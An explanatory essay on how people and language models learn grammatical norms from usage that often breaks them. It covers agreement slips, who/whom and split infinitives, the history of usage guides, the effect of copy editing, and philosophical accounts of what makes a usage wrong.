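# How Language Models Learn Norms from Usage That Breaks Them

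## What does it mean for usage to break its own rules?

Anyone who learns a language has to learn both how people use it and which uses count as correct. These differ, because English speakers regularly produce sentences that they, or their teachers and editors, consider wrong. Those sentences end up in the same conversations, letters and web pages that the next learner learns from. Both children and language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from this mixture; the models acquire their English from enormous collections of human text. Linguists have long argued about how a standard of correctness relates to a record full of mistakes, and similar questions arise about promises, traffic and table manners.

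Four sentences show how varied the mistakes are:

- The key to the cabinets are on the table.
- Who did you give it to?
- Between you and I, the plan will fail.
- She decided to quietly leave the room.

Some authority has condemned each of these, but actual practice supports some far more than others. We need a few terms to describe these differences. Usage is what people say, write or do, whether or not it is correct. A norm is a standard by which an act is correct or incorrect, and a rule is a norm that someone has put into words. A violation is an act that is incorrect under a norm, even if most people do it most of the time.

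### Slips

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is a slip, a violation that its author would correct on noticing it. The subject is one key, so the verb should be "is", but the plural "cabinets" next to the verb interferes with agreement. The example comes from *Broken Agreement* (Bock and Miller, 1991). Bock and Miller played sentence beginnings to 40 American students, who had to repeat each one quickly and finish the sentence. Beginnings with a singular subject followed by a plural noun, like "The key to the cabinets", came up 320 times, and the students used the wrong verb 50 times. Beginnings like "The key to the cabinet" came up equally often, and the students used the wrong verb twice.

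These students do not seem to have been correctly following a different rule, "match the verb to the nearest noun". If they had been, "The keys to the cabinet is" should be about as common as the reverse, "The key to the cabinets are", but it turned up only seven times in 320. *Minimal Interference from Possessor Phrases in the Production of Subject-Verb Agreement* (Nicol, Barss and Barker, 2016) gives one explanation of the imbalance: the singular is the default form, while the plural carries an extra marking that can leak onto the verb.

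Later experiments found the same pattern. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, list three in which speakers chose the wrong verb in about 8 to 25 percent of trials when a plural noun followed a singular subject, and in under 1 percent when both nouns were singular. They also asked 99 native speakers to fix whatever was wrong in sentences with mismatched verbs, and these readers repaired the mismatch about 93 percent of the time. A second group of 120 could tick a box to say that no edit was needed, and they still repaired it about 90 percent of the time. Both groups were correcting other people's sentences, so this is indirect evidence about what writers would do with their own. But the readers probably wouldn't have made these repairs if "the key are" sounded fine to them.

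A slip in language resembles a broken promise. Suppose someone promises to phone on Sunday, forgets, and apologises on Monday without being prompted. The apology shows that they accepted the norm of keeping promises even when they broke it.

### Living rules

LawProse's *Garner's Usage Tip of the Day* gives the usual rule that "who" is for subjects and "whom" is for the object of a verb or preposition. "Who did you give it to?" breaks this rule, though the same tip also says that "whom" is stilted in certain contexts. Many people who say "who" in this question would not correct it, and some would find the correction pompous. But other people still enforce the rule, which makes it a living rule, one that has force even though many or most people break it.

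Enforcement of the who/whom rule is easy to document. In *Breaking the Who/Whom Rule*, Tieken-Boon van Ostade (2024) found that 64 of 77 English usage guides published between 1770 and 2010 covered the choice between "who" and "whom". One guide she quotes, from 2010, calls "who" as a direct object "wrong but very common." She also found 194 remarks on the choice in television and film dialogue, 143 of them plain corrections. In the British thriller *Roadkill*, a senior lawyer snaps at a junior for asking "Told by who?"

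How often people use "who" where the rule requires "whom" depends on the setting and the construction. Kikuchi, in *On Whom in American English from 1990*, counted both words in a 450-million-word collection of American speech and writing from 1990 to 2012. Directly after a preposition, "who" made up 61 percent of the cases in speech and 19 percent in academic prose. Those figures overstate the violations because they include correct phrases such as "a question of who pays". When Kikuchi narrowed the search to full questions that open with a preposition, such as "To whom did they sell it?", there were 144 cases of "whom" and one of "who". In clipped questions such as "By whom?", the spoken material had 13 of each. When the preposition goes to the end, as in "Who did you give it to?", "whom" hardly appears. So the same speakers who ignore the rule in one construction follow it almost perfectly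 in another.

"Between you and I" is a stranger case. Taylor (2025), in *My object pronouns are nominative and reflexive*, points out that nearly all native speakers would reject "Give those papers to I". Yet many will say "Give those papers to John and I". Taylor suggests that they store "and I" as a chunk and drop it into the sentence whatever its grammatical role. If so, these speakers have nothing to notice and correct, unlike the student who made the mistake with the key and the cabinets.

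"Between you and I" is an old phrase, and educated people use it too. Language Log's *Between you and I*, a post on a blog by linguists, finds it in a White House aide's message and in *The Merchant of Venice*, and reports 233 instances in a database of literature, against 1,162 of "between you and me". When "him" or "he" replaces "you", the more common form depends on the collection. Language Log's *More conjoined pronoun case counts* (2025) reports 474 instances of "between him and I" and "between he and I" together in a large collection of online news, against 414 of the versions ending in "me". In the collection that Kikuchi used, the versions with "me" lead by 84 to 17. LawProse's *Just between you and ME*, a lesson for legal writers, calls the phrase "pervasive" but still "invariably wrong".

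Speeding is a similar case. A driver who keeps to the limit on an open motorway will see many other cars go past. But the police still fine people for speeding, and few of the drivers they fine claim that there is no speed limit.

### Paper rules

"To quietly leave" is a split infinitive because an adverb comes between "to" and its verb. English writers had split infinitives for centuries before nineteenth-century grammarians popularised a ban on them. The ban is a paper rule, meaning one that never described usage, so nobody could have worked it out by reading careful writers. Even so, teachers taught it, editors enforced it, and some prose came to comply. That compliance followed the rule, whereas English speakers were already making verbs agree with their subjects before anyone wrote down a rule for it.

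Manners have paper rules too. The Victorians had a maxim, often credited to the prime minister William Gladstone, that one should chew each mouthful thirty-two times, but probably almost no one did.

Slips, living rules and paper rules are not sharply separated, and a case can move from one category to another. For some speakers "between you and I" is a slip that makes them wince, while for others it is the normal phrase. In Kikuchi's figures, the overall frequency of "whom" fell by about a fifth between the early 1990s and 2010–2012. A rule stops being a living rule once nobody enforces it. To classify a case, we therefore have to ask who breaks the norm, whether they would take it back, and whether anyone else would object. The answers can differ between speakers and between decades.

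### Two kinds of claim

Disputes over such sentences often go wrong because one side is making a descriptive claim and the other a normative one. A descriptive claim is about what people do and how often, such as "Americans often say 'who' after a preposition." A normative claim is about what is correct or what people ought to do, such as "They should say 'whom'." Both can be true, and philosophers since David Hume have disputed whether descriptive claims, however many, can establish a normative one.

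"Most usage guides condemn 'between you and I'" is a descriptive claim about norms, though it sounds normative. One can check it by counting guides, and a person who thinks the guides are silly can still accept it. The distinction matters for language models because a model may reproduce people's judgments about usage even if it is unclear whether it applies any standard of its own.

### How a language model learns from text

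The first stage of building a language model produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers gather a very large body of writing, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions in the larger systems. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

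The usual penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It has a consequence that is worth working through. Suppose that in the training text "The key to the cabinets" is followed by "are" 15 percent of the time and by "is" the rest of the time. (That is roughly the laboratory rate for hurried speech; edited prose would have less.) If the model gives "are" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

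−0.15 ln *p* − 0.85 ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is the probability the model gives to "are", the average loss is smallest where 0.15/*p* = 0.85/(1 − *p*), which means at *p* = 0.15. A model that matches the writers' error rate has an average loss of 0.42. One that treats "are" as a mistake and gives it a probability of only 1 percent has an average loss of 0.70, and training will push that probability back towards 15 percent. The formula does not mark any token as an error. If the model then writes by sampling each token from the probabilities it has learned, it will make the mistake as often as the writers did.

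A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as if it were writing an exam. An aligned model is a base model that its developers have trained further, typically on sample requests paired with good replies. People or other models then compare rival answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more probable. This adds approval and disapproval, which plain prediction lacks. It also makes aligned models harder to use as evidence of what prediction can teach, because a judge looking for helpful answers may unintentionally reward tidy grammar.

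### The puzzle

By the arithmetic above, a model should learn the mistakes in its training data. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) raises this concern, noting that models trained on human writing may learn errors of the key-and-cabinets type.

Early in training, models do look like simple copiers. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested small base models at many points during training. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" whatever the subject, because "is" is more frequent. Then they began to match the verb to the noun right before it, which led to errors like "the key to the cabinets are." After that they improved on every type of sentence until training ended. This later improvement suggests that models may make fewer errors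 than their training text, but it does not yet show that they do, because the test counts a model as correct whenever it gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that exactly copied a 15 percent error rate would get a perfect score.

What models write is more telling. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), summing up earlier comparisons with human prose, describes model-written text as highly coherent and grammatically well-formed. Models can also write correct sentences directly after faulty ones. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025), a model called Aya corrected a learner's sentence that had a stray capital in the middle and "half way" as two words. But in the same study another model, TowerLLM, responded to a misspelled English sentence with a Spanish one. The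 models in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement in humans* (2023) were better than people at judging grammatical sentences, but did little better than chance when a distracting noun stood close to the verb, a case people could handle.

For a given norm and kind of context, let *e* be the share of cases in the training text that violate the norm, and *m* the share in what the model writes in the same kind of context. A model that only copied frequencies would have *m* = *e*. But a model can write with *m* below *e*, and the puzzle is what accounts for the difference. The comparison must hold the type of text fixed, since a model that imitates newspapers will make fewer errors than a chat log simply because newspapers contain fewer. It also requires choosing a norm before counting errors, so anyone who says that a model writes "better" than its training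 text has already chosen a standard.

People do something similar. Readers in Qian and Levy's experiments repaired sentences in ways that broadly matched how often speakers make each type of error. They seem to have had a fair sense of both what is correct and how people go wrong, and knowing how common an error was did not lead them to accept it.

The puzzle also gets harder with each kind of case. With slips, *e* is small and most of the text follows the norm. With living rules, *e* can exceed one half, at least in casual text, and a model that simply followed the majority would commit more violations than its sources. With paper rules, nothing in the original usage shows that a rule exists, so a model that can avoid split infinitives on request must have learned the ban from something other than how often people split them.

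## Where did the disputed rules of English come from?

In 1672 the poet John Dryden went through the plays of Ben Jonson looking for bad grammar. He objected to a line in *Catiline*, "The bodies that those souls were frighted from", because it ended with "from". He called this a common fault in Jonson and said he had recently noticed it in his own writing. For the 1684 edition of his essay on drama, he changed "the age I live in" to "the age in which I live" and moved other final prepositions too.

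Historians usually credit Dryden with first stating the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. He can't have got it by observing how good writers wrote, since he took his examples of the error from Jonson and himself, and he gave no argument for it. Latin probably influenced him, since its prepositions normally come before their nouns and he wrote elsewhere that he checked doubtful English by translating it into Latin. But he may also have been expressing an unease that others already felt. Kostadinova (2018), in *Language prescriptivism*, describes work by the linguist Nuria Yáñez-Bouza, who found that final prepositions had grown steadily more common until the rise stopped in the seventeenth century. Yáñez-Bouza suspects that writers had begun to sense something wrong with them well before schoolbooks condemned them.

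### Correcting the best authors

Robert Lowth, later Bishop of London, found fault in the same way on a larger scale in *A Short Introduction to English Grammar* (1762). He accepted Jonathan Swift's old complaint that English "offends against every part of grammar" and thought it true even of the most respected authors. He took his examples of "false syntax" from Shakespeare, Milton, Donne, Pope, the King James Bible and Swift himself.

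Lowth drew his standard from the regular part of English usage and used it to correct the rest, so he could find a rule in the work of writers who broke it. For example, the essayist Joseph Addison had written "Who should I meet the other night, but my old friend?" Lowth held that the pronoun should be "whom" because the person met is the object of the verb. Addison and nearly everyone else already followed this pattern with other pronouns, writing "I met him" and not "I met he". Lowth extended it to "who", where usage varied.

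This method is weak because usage usually offers more than one pattern to extend. The "who" in Addison's question comes at the front of the sentence, where English normally puts subjects, and a speaker who says "Who did you meet?" may be following that pattern instead. Nothing in Addison's prose shows which of the two patterns a rule should extend.

Grammarians had other arguments for such cases. One was Latin, although Lowth said that a Latin parallel should not settle an English question. Another was logic, as in the rule in Lowth's second edition that two negatives cancel out, so that "I don't know nothing" ought to mean that I know something. No listener takes it that way, and in Spanish the double negative is correct. A third was earlier usage or original meaning, as when people insist that "decimate" must mean killing one in ten because the Romans used it that way.

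Some rules were written after the change they called for had already happened. Tieken-Boon van Ostade, whose counts of usage guides came up earlier, searched eighteenth-century texts for the double negatives that grammarians of the time gave as examples of bad English. Kostadinova reports that she found none. Double negatives had apparently already dropped out of the standard variety, the form of a language that schools teach and publishers print, though poorer speakers went on using them. Readers of printed books would hardly have needed the rule, but it did help to mark off people who talked differently.

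Lowth was milder about final prepositions than his reputation suggests. He called the construction an idiom "which our language is strongly inclined to", apparently ending the clause with a preposition as a joke. He said that it suited conversation and familiar writing, and only thought that placing the preposition earlier was more graceful in a solemn style. His advice therefore depended on register, the style of language that suits a situation. Lindley Murray, an American lawyer living near York, borrowed heavily from Lowth for his own *English Grammar* of 1795, which he wrote for a girls' school. Murray kept Lowth's remark but moved its final preposition, calling the idiom one "to which our language is strongly inclined."

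Murray's book became the model for grammar teaching in American schools. He valued grammar partly as discipline. In Language Log's *The politics of "prescriptivism"* (2011), the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg quotes Murray's hope that studying it would keep the young from "frivolous pursuits" and sensual pleasure. Nunberg also describes the radical journalist William Cobbett, who used grammar to correct the powerful. Cobbett wrote a grammar for soldiers, sailors, apprentices and plough-boys, and took his examples of bad English from the Prince Regent, the Home Secretary and the Duke of Wellington.

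### A long-lived list of complaints

In 1770, Robert Baker published what historians regard as the first usage guide, a handbook of disputed points for native speakers who are unsure which form to choose. Baker thought "no fewer than a hundred" more elegant than "no less than a hundred", and he presented this as his own preference. Most guides since then have covered the choice between "less" and "fewer".

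Researchers at Leiden University have made it possible to follow such complaints through time. Their database, the Hyper Usage Guide of English or HUGE, covers 77 guides published between 1770 and 2010 and catalogues 123 usage problems, according to Smith (2024), in *Determining Levels of Prescriptivism in American English Usage Guides*. Kostadinova lists how many of the guides deal with each problem. Some of her figures, with the shares worked out:

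| Disputed point | Guides (of 77) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" or "will" | 65 | 84% |
| "Who" or "whom" | 63 | 82% |
| Split infinitive | 62 | 81% |
| "I" for "me", as in "between you and I" | 61 | 79% |
| Singular "they" | 59 | 77% |
| Preposition at the end | 50 | 65% |
| "That" or "which" | 44 | 57% |
| Verb agreeing with a noun in between | 35 | 45% |

(Tieken-Boon van Ostade later counted 64 for "who" and "whom".) The last row is the error in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which fewer than half of the guide writers covered. That makes sense if guides exist to settle disputes, since almost nobody defends "the key are". A person who studied only usage guides would therefore get a distorted picture of which norms English speakers hold most firmly.

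The counts show only which topics came up. The same complaints have lasted, but the guides differ a good deal in their advice. Smith and a second rater scored 11 current American guides on eight of these problems, from 1 for rejecting the traditional rule to 4 for upholding it everywhere. The average was 3.50 for "I" in place of "me" and 1.45 for "none" with a plural verb, as in "none of them are ready". One of the guide writers points out that the plural has been available since Old English. Scores for singular "they" ranged from 1 to 4. Patricia O'Conner called it a mistake in the 2009 edition of her guide but accepted it with words like "anyone" in the 2019 edition. About 36 percent of all entries in Smith's sample favoured breaking the traditional rule.

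### The descriptive reply

Linguists call most of this tradition prescriptivism, which means telling speakers to adopt certain forms whether or not their own usage supports them. In the twentieth century, linguists began to check the rules against counts of what people wrote. Charles Fries did this for "shall" and "will" in 1925, comparing about 60 grammars with the language of British and American plays. Grammarians had long taught that "I shall go" merely predicts while "I will go" expresses resolve, and that the meanings swap with "you" and "he". According to Kostadinova, Fries found that "will" was more common than "shall" with "I" and "we" in statements, where the grammarians had prescribed "shall".

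For *Current English Usage* (1932), Sterling Leonard asked panels of editors, authors, teachers and linguists to rate disputed expressions, and the panels accepted many that the textbooks condemned. Both Leonard's ratings and Fries's counts support descriptive claims, but the ratings describe norms, meaning what people approve of rather than what they do, so the two can differ. For example, someone may regularly say "who" for "whom" and still rate it wrong.

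The quarrel became public in 1961, when the Merriam company published *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*. Its editor, Philip Gove, wanted to record usage rather than correct it, and the entry for "ain't" noted that many cultivated speakers used the word in conversation. Newspapers attacked the dictionary, and the historian Jacques Barzun called it "the longest political pamphlet ever put together by a party." A rival publisher conceived the *American Heritage Dictionary* in response, and its editors had a panel of writers and public figures vote on disputed points. Nunberg thinks the episode changed what the argument was about. He says that writers rarely described views on usage as conservative or liberal before the 1950s, and that the opposition between "prescriptivism" and "descriptivism" is a twentieth-century invention.

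Apart from the question of "I" for "me", Gove's critics had a reasonable point that a record of English would be incomplete if it omitted people's objections to "ain't". Later reference works have mostly tried to report both the usage and the objections. *Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of English Usage*, first published in 1989, traces the history of each dispute with quotations from real writers. It was the least prescriptive guide in Smith's sample, with an average of 1.81, against 3.56 for *The Elements of Style* by William Strunk and E. B. White. Yet its editors still give advice. They consider "between you and I" probably safe in casual speech but tell readers to avoid it in essays because it seems to have no place in modern edited prose.

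Bryan Garner, a lawyer and lexicographer, is far more willing to call things wrong, but he too came to grade errors by how far they have spread. His Language-Change Index, which he introduced in 2009, has five stages:

1. A small minority uses the new form, and others reject it.
2. The form has spread to many people, but standard usage still excludes it.
3. Even many educated people use it, though careful writers avoid it.
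4. Nearly everyone uses it, and only a few holdouts object.
5. Everyone accepts it.

For the 2016 edition, Garner added ratios from Google's collection of scanned books, showing how many times the preferred form appears in print for each appearance of the other. His index lets a writer call a usage common and still wrong without contradiction, because stages two and three describe such usages. Counting doesn't answer the philosophical question of why an error should stop being one at stage five, or at any other stage.

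### When rules fail to move usage

Grammarians' influence on the language is hard to measure, because a form they condemn may already be dying out. Xavier Dekeyser compared 60 nineteenth-century British grammars and error books with three million words of novels, essays, letters and other prose. According to Kostadinova, he found no effect on how usage developed over the century, though the "incorrect" forms were more common in colloquial texts than in formal ones. American grammarians of the time furiously attacked "the house is being built", then a fairly new construction, but it kept spreading.

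French has two common ways to talk about the future, "elle va chanter" (she is going to sing) and the inflected "elle chantera" (she will sing). Comeau and Villeneuve note in *The future in a Continental French dialect* that for centuries grammarians explained the choice by nearness in time, with "va chanter" for events close at hand. Some varieties do work like that, including conservative Acadian French in eastern Canada. But in Quebec and France, the best predictor is whether the sentence is negative. Negative sentences strongly favour the inflected form, a pattern that the grammarians' explanation does not account for.

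Poplack and Dion (2009), in *Prescription vs. praxis*, compared centuries of French grammars with recorded speech from Quebec. The grammarians disagreed about what each form of the future tense meant, and speakers' usage changed independently of the grammars. *Long tail of language change* cites Poplack and Dion's finding that the inflected form made up 36 percent of futures in affirmative sentences in the late nineteenth century, and describes its steady replacement since then. The same article mentions that a substantial number of speakers who were recorded again later in life used the inflected form more than they had before, even while the community was giving it up.

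This is good evidence that a rule can remain in grammar books for centuries without governing speech. It is weaker evidence about prohibitions. Poplack argues in *Categories of grammar and categories of speech* that French grammarians were mainly trying to assign every form its own context, so that no two forms would mean the same thing, rather than to eliminate one form. The evidence also comes from conversation, which people don't edit as they do writing.

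### When rules change the record

Prescription has had its clearest success in English with the rule against using "which" in restrictive clauses. A restrictive relative clause narrows down what a noun refers to, as in "the car that I drive". A nonrestrictive one adds a detail between commas, as in "my car, which is black". Good writers had long used either "that" or "which" in restrictive clauses. In 1926, H. W. Fowler suggested that English would be clearer if writers kept "that" for restrictive clauses and "which" for nonrestrictive ones. He admitted that some writers already did this, but that most writers, and the best ones, did not. In 1959, *The Elements of Style* turned his suggestion into advice, saying that careful writers go "which-hunting" and remove "which" from restrictive clauses.

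Lars Hinrichs, Benedikt Szmrecsanyi and Axel Bohmann measured what happened next, in a study that the Linguistic Society of America summarised in *Which-hunting and the hegemony of style guides* (2015). They examined 16,868 restrictive clauses about things rather than people, drawn from four matched corpora (collections of text assembled for research). Two corpora contain American writing and two British, with one of each pair from 1961 and the other from 1991 or 1992. Each holds about a million words of published prose, in samples of roughly 2,000 words from the press, general non-fiction, academic writing and fiction. Over the three decades, writers shifted heavily from "which" to "that", and Americans led the change. *Sacred That and Wicked Which* (Bohmann and Schultz, 2011), an earlier paper from the same project, found that by 1991 "which" was by far the rarest option in the American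 texts, rarer even than leaving the pronoun out ("the car I drive").

To test whether the guides caused the shift towards "that", the researchers checked whether texts that favoured it also obeyed other rules. These texts had fewer passive verbs, as the guides recommend, but more prepositions at the end of sentences, which the older guides forbid. All three habits are relatively informal, and "that" is what people normally say. The team concluded that prescription works best when it pushes writers towards the less formal choice. The guides therefore explain only part of the change, because written English was becoming more like speech anyway. In Language Log's *Which-hunting — and relative decline?* (2015), Mark Liberman adds that the curves for "which" and "that" in Google's scanned books do bend at about 1959, but several kinds of relative clause had been getting rarer since 1900, whatever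 the pronoun.

Copy editing provides more direct evidence. Jonathon Owen, a copy editor with a degree in linguistics, compared texts before and after editing and reported the results in Visual Thesaurus' *How Copy Editors Are Killing Restrictive "Which"*. In just under 35,000 words of unedited prose, he found 106 cases of "that" and 20 of "which" where either word would have worked. Editors changed 12 of the 20 to "that", which raised the ratio of "that" to "which" from about 5 to 1 to more than 14 to 1. The sample is small, but a general drift in taste can't explain the difference between two versions of the same text.

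### Print as filtered usage

Owen's figures also show what happens to usage on its way into print. Suppose writers choose a form in a share *w* of the possible cases, and editors replace a fraction *r* of those. The share that readers see is

*w*(1 − *r*)

In Owen's sample, *w* is 20/126, or about 16 percent, and *r* is 0.6, so about 6 percent remains. Owen says most published text goes through at least two rounds of editing. If a second editor replaced the same fraction of what was left, the share would drop to about 2.5 percent. A linguist who found that figure in a corpus of books might conclude that American authors hardly ever write restrictive "which", when they had written it about one time in six.

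Editors also remove other disputed forms. Kostadinova cites a study in which split infinitives practically vanish from consciously edited texts between 1640 and 1920, and she warns that a form can disappear from a corpus in this way while people still use it. Editing may also explain part of the gap Kikuchi found between speech and academic prose in the use of "who" directly after a preposition. Owen blames Microsoft Word's grammar checker for prompting many writers to replace "which" before an editor sees the text.

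A base model trained on the published versions would copy the 6 percent or the 2.5 percent. Compared with the original drafts, its English would seem corrected, although the editors had made the corrections. The error rate *e* from the previous section therefore has to come from the training text itself, not from writers' unedited drafts. This is harder with web collections because they mix heavily edited books and newspapers with forum posts that nobody checked, usually without recording which is which.

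Human readers learn from the filtered record too. In the comments under Liberman's post, a self-described millennial wrote that some sentences with restrictive "which" felt like English from another dialect. *The Elements of Style* had been advising American writers to remove restrictive "which" since before this reader was born.

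## What makes a usage wrong if many people use it?

By the time that young reader started reading American print, editors had made restrictive "which" rare, and its rarity was apparently enough to make it sound foreign. But counts alone don't show that "the car which I drive" is incorrect, since plenty of correct sentences are rare, or that "between you and I" is correct, even if there are hundreds of examples of it. Linguists and philosophers can agree on how often a form is used and still disagree about what makes it wrong, or whether anything does.

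### Standards without orders

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who co-wrote a large descriptive grammar of English, has spent years attacking usage guides. Pullum (2018), in *The Perennial Difficulty of Defining What ‘Descriptive’ Means in Grammar*, mentions a colleague who keeps trying to persuade him that his descriptive work has a prescriptive subtext. Pullum thinks that a grammar states what is correct, but he denies that this makes it prescriptive.

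In *Formalism, grammatical rules, and normativity*, Pullum (2019) calls a statement normative if it is about how things ought to be by some standard. He uses "prescriptive" only for attempts to change how people talk. "Colour adjectives follow the noun in French" is normative in his sense because it sorts phrases into correct and incorrect ones, even though it isn't an instruction to speak French.

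Pullum thinks a grammar has to be normative because it can't be a list of what people have said. Speakers keep producing new sentences, and a grammar has to sort those into correct and incorrect too. It also has to be useful to foreign learners, who, as he points out in *Rules of Grammar*, want to know what it would be right to say, not native speakers' slips of the tongue.

Pullum's example of an incorrect sentence is "Fetch quickly it". Calling it ungrammatical implies that you should avoid it if you want people to take you as speaking English the way people usually speak it. It doesn't imply that nobody has said it, that people are unlikely to say it, or that nobody ought to say it. An actor playing a foreigner should say it if it is in the script, and a prisoner writing a forced confession might put in subtle mistakes so that people at home will notice. Pullum gets the idea of a conditional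 requirement from the philosopher Alan Millar, who holds that anyone who joins a practice becomes committed to its rules and can meet that commitment by following the rules or by leaving the practice.

Pullum also uses a distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew in 1969. Regulative rules govern an activity that could go on without them, while constitutive rules define the activity. A runner who knocks down her rivals breaks a rule but is still running a marathon. Someone who moves a knight six squares straight up the board isn't playing chess. Pullum thinks the rules of grammar are constitutive, in that they define what it is to use the language, and that prescriptivists wrongly treat them as regulative, like a code of good behaviour.

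The chess comparison isn't exact, since a person who says "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is still speaking English. Pullum can allow for this because he treats a grammar as a set of separate constraints, and a sentence can violate one while satisfying most of the others. By his analysis, George W. Bush's question "Is our children learning?" met every constraint of English except subject-verb agreement, which is why people could tell what he meant. Sometimes the constraints leave no fully correct option. "Either I or my brother" doesn't quite fit with "am", "is" or "are", so every version is slightly wrong, however often people choose it.

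Pullum insists that evidence about speakers still decides what the constraints are, even if frequency doesn't. He appeals to how native speakers usually behave and react when nothing distracts them. Recorded usage and speakers' intuitions can both mislead, so a linguist has to adjust each in light of the other. If a proposed rule excludes sentences that speakers regularly use and accept, the linguist should reject the rule. If an isolated sentence breaks a rule that fits nearly everything else, and speakers find it wrong, the linguist can treat it as a slip.

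Slips and paper rules are easy to classify on this view. The key-and-cabinets sentence is fairly common but incorrect, because speakers themselves reject it. The ban on split infinitives is not a rule of Standard English, because good writers have ignored it for centuries. Pullum cites the grammarian George Curme, who filled pages with literary examples of split infinitives and thought that the best authors used them more freely than minor authors, who feared criticism. One can still state the ban precisely and follow it, but it would then define a narrower kind of English, which a writer is free to give up.

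Living rules are harder, because speakers react differently to "Who did you give it to?" and "between you and I." Pullum imagines English as millions of slightly different sets of constraints that overlap enough for people to understand each other, with no single correct set. He compares dialects to calculators. MATLAB evaluates 4^3^2 from the left, as 64 squared, and gives 4,096. Google evaluates it from the right, as 4 to the ninth power, and gives 262,144. Typing it into MATLAB to get the larger number is a mistake, but that doesn't make Google's notation inferior. Likewise, "I don't want no onions" is incorrect in Standard English but correct in many other dialects.

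This is a good answer to snobbery about dialects, but it doesn't settle the quarrel over "whom", because the senior lawyer in *Roadkill* and the junior he corrects would both say they speak Standard English. To decide which of them is right about "whom", we would need to know whose reactions define the standard variety, and Pullum's account doesn't specify this.

### Paths in a field

Geoffrey Sampson, a linguist who works with large collections of text, thinks there is usually no line between right and wrong usage. In *Grammar Without Grammaticality*, Sampson (2007) compares a language to paths across open grassland. Some are wide and well trodden, others are barely visible, and no fence stops anyone from walking a new way. One of his examples is "Whatever" as a complete, scornful reply. A linguistics teacher in the 1960s could have offered it as an impossible English sentence, but then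 somebody found a use for it and people understood.

Sampson supports the picture with a count of noun phrases in SUSANNE, a collection of about 130,000 words of published American English with its grammatical structure labelled throughout. He sorted 34,914 noun phrases by pattern, such as "the" followed by a singular noun. The most common pattern, a singular personal pronoun on its own, occurred 3,749 times. At the other extreme, 2,904 patterns occurred once each, and together they made up about one noun phrase in twelve. The frequencies in between fell away smoothly. Take a pattern that occurs once in every *x* words. The share of all noun phrases whose patterns are that rare or rarer was roughly

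3.1 × *x*^(−0.3)

If the trend continues in larger collections, one noun phrase in 20 has a pattern that occurs no more than once in a million words, and about one in 160 has a pattern that occurs no more than once in a billion. No gap in frequency would then separate rare but correct patterns from mistakes.

The count shows that no frequency cut-off separates correct patterns from mistakes, but the two may still differ. As critics of an earlier version of the argument pointed out, a few ordinary rules can combine to produce a very rare result. The pattern in "Fulton County, which receives none of this money" occurred only once, yet no reader would hesitate over it. Sampson asks in response how a linguist could then tell a rare correct pattern from a rare mistake. He doesn't trust intuition to do it. He notes that the linguist William Labov met Philadelphians who sincerely said they had never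 heard sentences like "John is smoking a lot any more" and couldn't interpret them, although they used the construction themselves.

Sampson's position is milder than Pullum's summary of it. Pullum takes him to hold that the only objective claims about language are claims about what has occurred in a corpus. Sampson was dismayed that Pullum had compared grammar to ethics and aesthetics, where Sampson thinks nothing is correct or incorrect, but he admits that English has some categorical rules. He found no case of "the" following its noun in 100 million words of British English, and he is willing to call such sequences ungrammatical, along with failures of agreement. Kilgarriff, in *Grammar is to meaning as the law is to good behaviour*, found most of Sampson's case strong and picked out these rules as the striking exception.

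I think... 

People break off like that all the time in recorded speech, yet no grammarian would list the fragment as a sentence pattern of English. Occurrence alone doesn't seem to be enough to establish a pattern, and Sampson's own concessions support this. Unlike "table the", which practically never occurs, agreement failures do occur, as Bock and Miller found, so he can't be calling them ungrammatical because they are missing from the record. He also cites a 51-year-old woman's question, "Am what I doing is worthwhile?", as evidence that adults occasionally make mistakes in forming questions. A tally of what people have said would include her question without marking it as a mistake.

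Sampson's picture suits paper rules well, since a ban that never described usage sets no real boundary. For living rules, it lets us count who says "whom" and where. Sampson recognizes that some forms also hurt a speaker's social standing, and gives "that girl which you know her" as an example. But that harm depends on how listeners respond, so counting sentences won't reveal it.

### Which corrections are reasonable?

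In *Linguistic Prescriptivism*, the philosophers Alex Barber and Robert Stainton ask what prescriptivists believe and whether any of it is defensible. They begin with a definition of prescriptivism that they expect to fail: "There are norms governing language use, and they should be followed." Almost everyone agrees with that, because it covers the norms against lying and inciting violence. Restricting it to how people say things, as opposed to what they say, doesn't help much, because a doctor who asked for a stool sample in the crudest possible words would offend even people who have never worried about a split infinitive.

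Their third definition is more promising. By this definition, a language, or some standard version of it, consists of norms that one can specify, and anyone who fails to respect them is mistaken. Both sides might accept this as a description of their quarrel. But Pullum would then come close to being a prescriptivist, and so would every lecturer who corrects the grammar in student essays. Adding that prescriptivists resist change doesn't fix the definition, because Jonathan Swift wanted to improve English as well as preserve it, and the Académie française promotes new words, such as "ordinateur" for "computer".

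Barber and Stainton conclude that no single belief unites the people we call prescriptivists. Some people use the word as an insult and others as praise, and the practice it describes mixes sensible advice with nonsense. They propose the term "language norming" instead, which covers any attempt to evaluate language use by a norm. They think rejecting all norming would be hypocritical, since telling people they may split infinitives is as normative as telling them they may not. They defend some norming on practical grounds and some on aesthetic, moral or political ones, such as Quebec's laws to protect French, but they want an argument for each case.

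Their practical argument is that people need a common standard and current practice is a sensible default, so other things being equal we should follow it. This avoids Hume's problem because it doesn't derive a normative conclusion from descriptive claims alone. The need for a common standard is a normative premise, and a reader can reject it.

The argument supports correcting slips, at least in print, because verbs agree with their subjects in current practice. It does not support the ban on split infinitives, which Barber and Stainton explicitly decline to defend. They also object that pointless rules serve to exclude people. In British spelling, "practice" is the noun and "practise" is the verb, and a job applicant who mixes them up may suffer for it even though the mistake confuses no reader.

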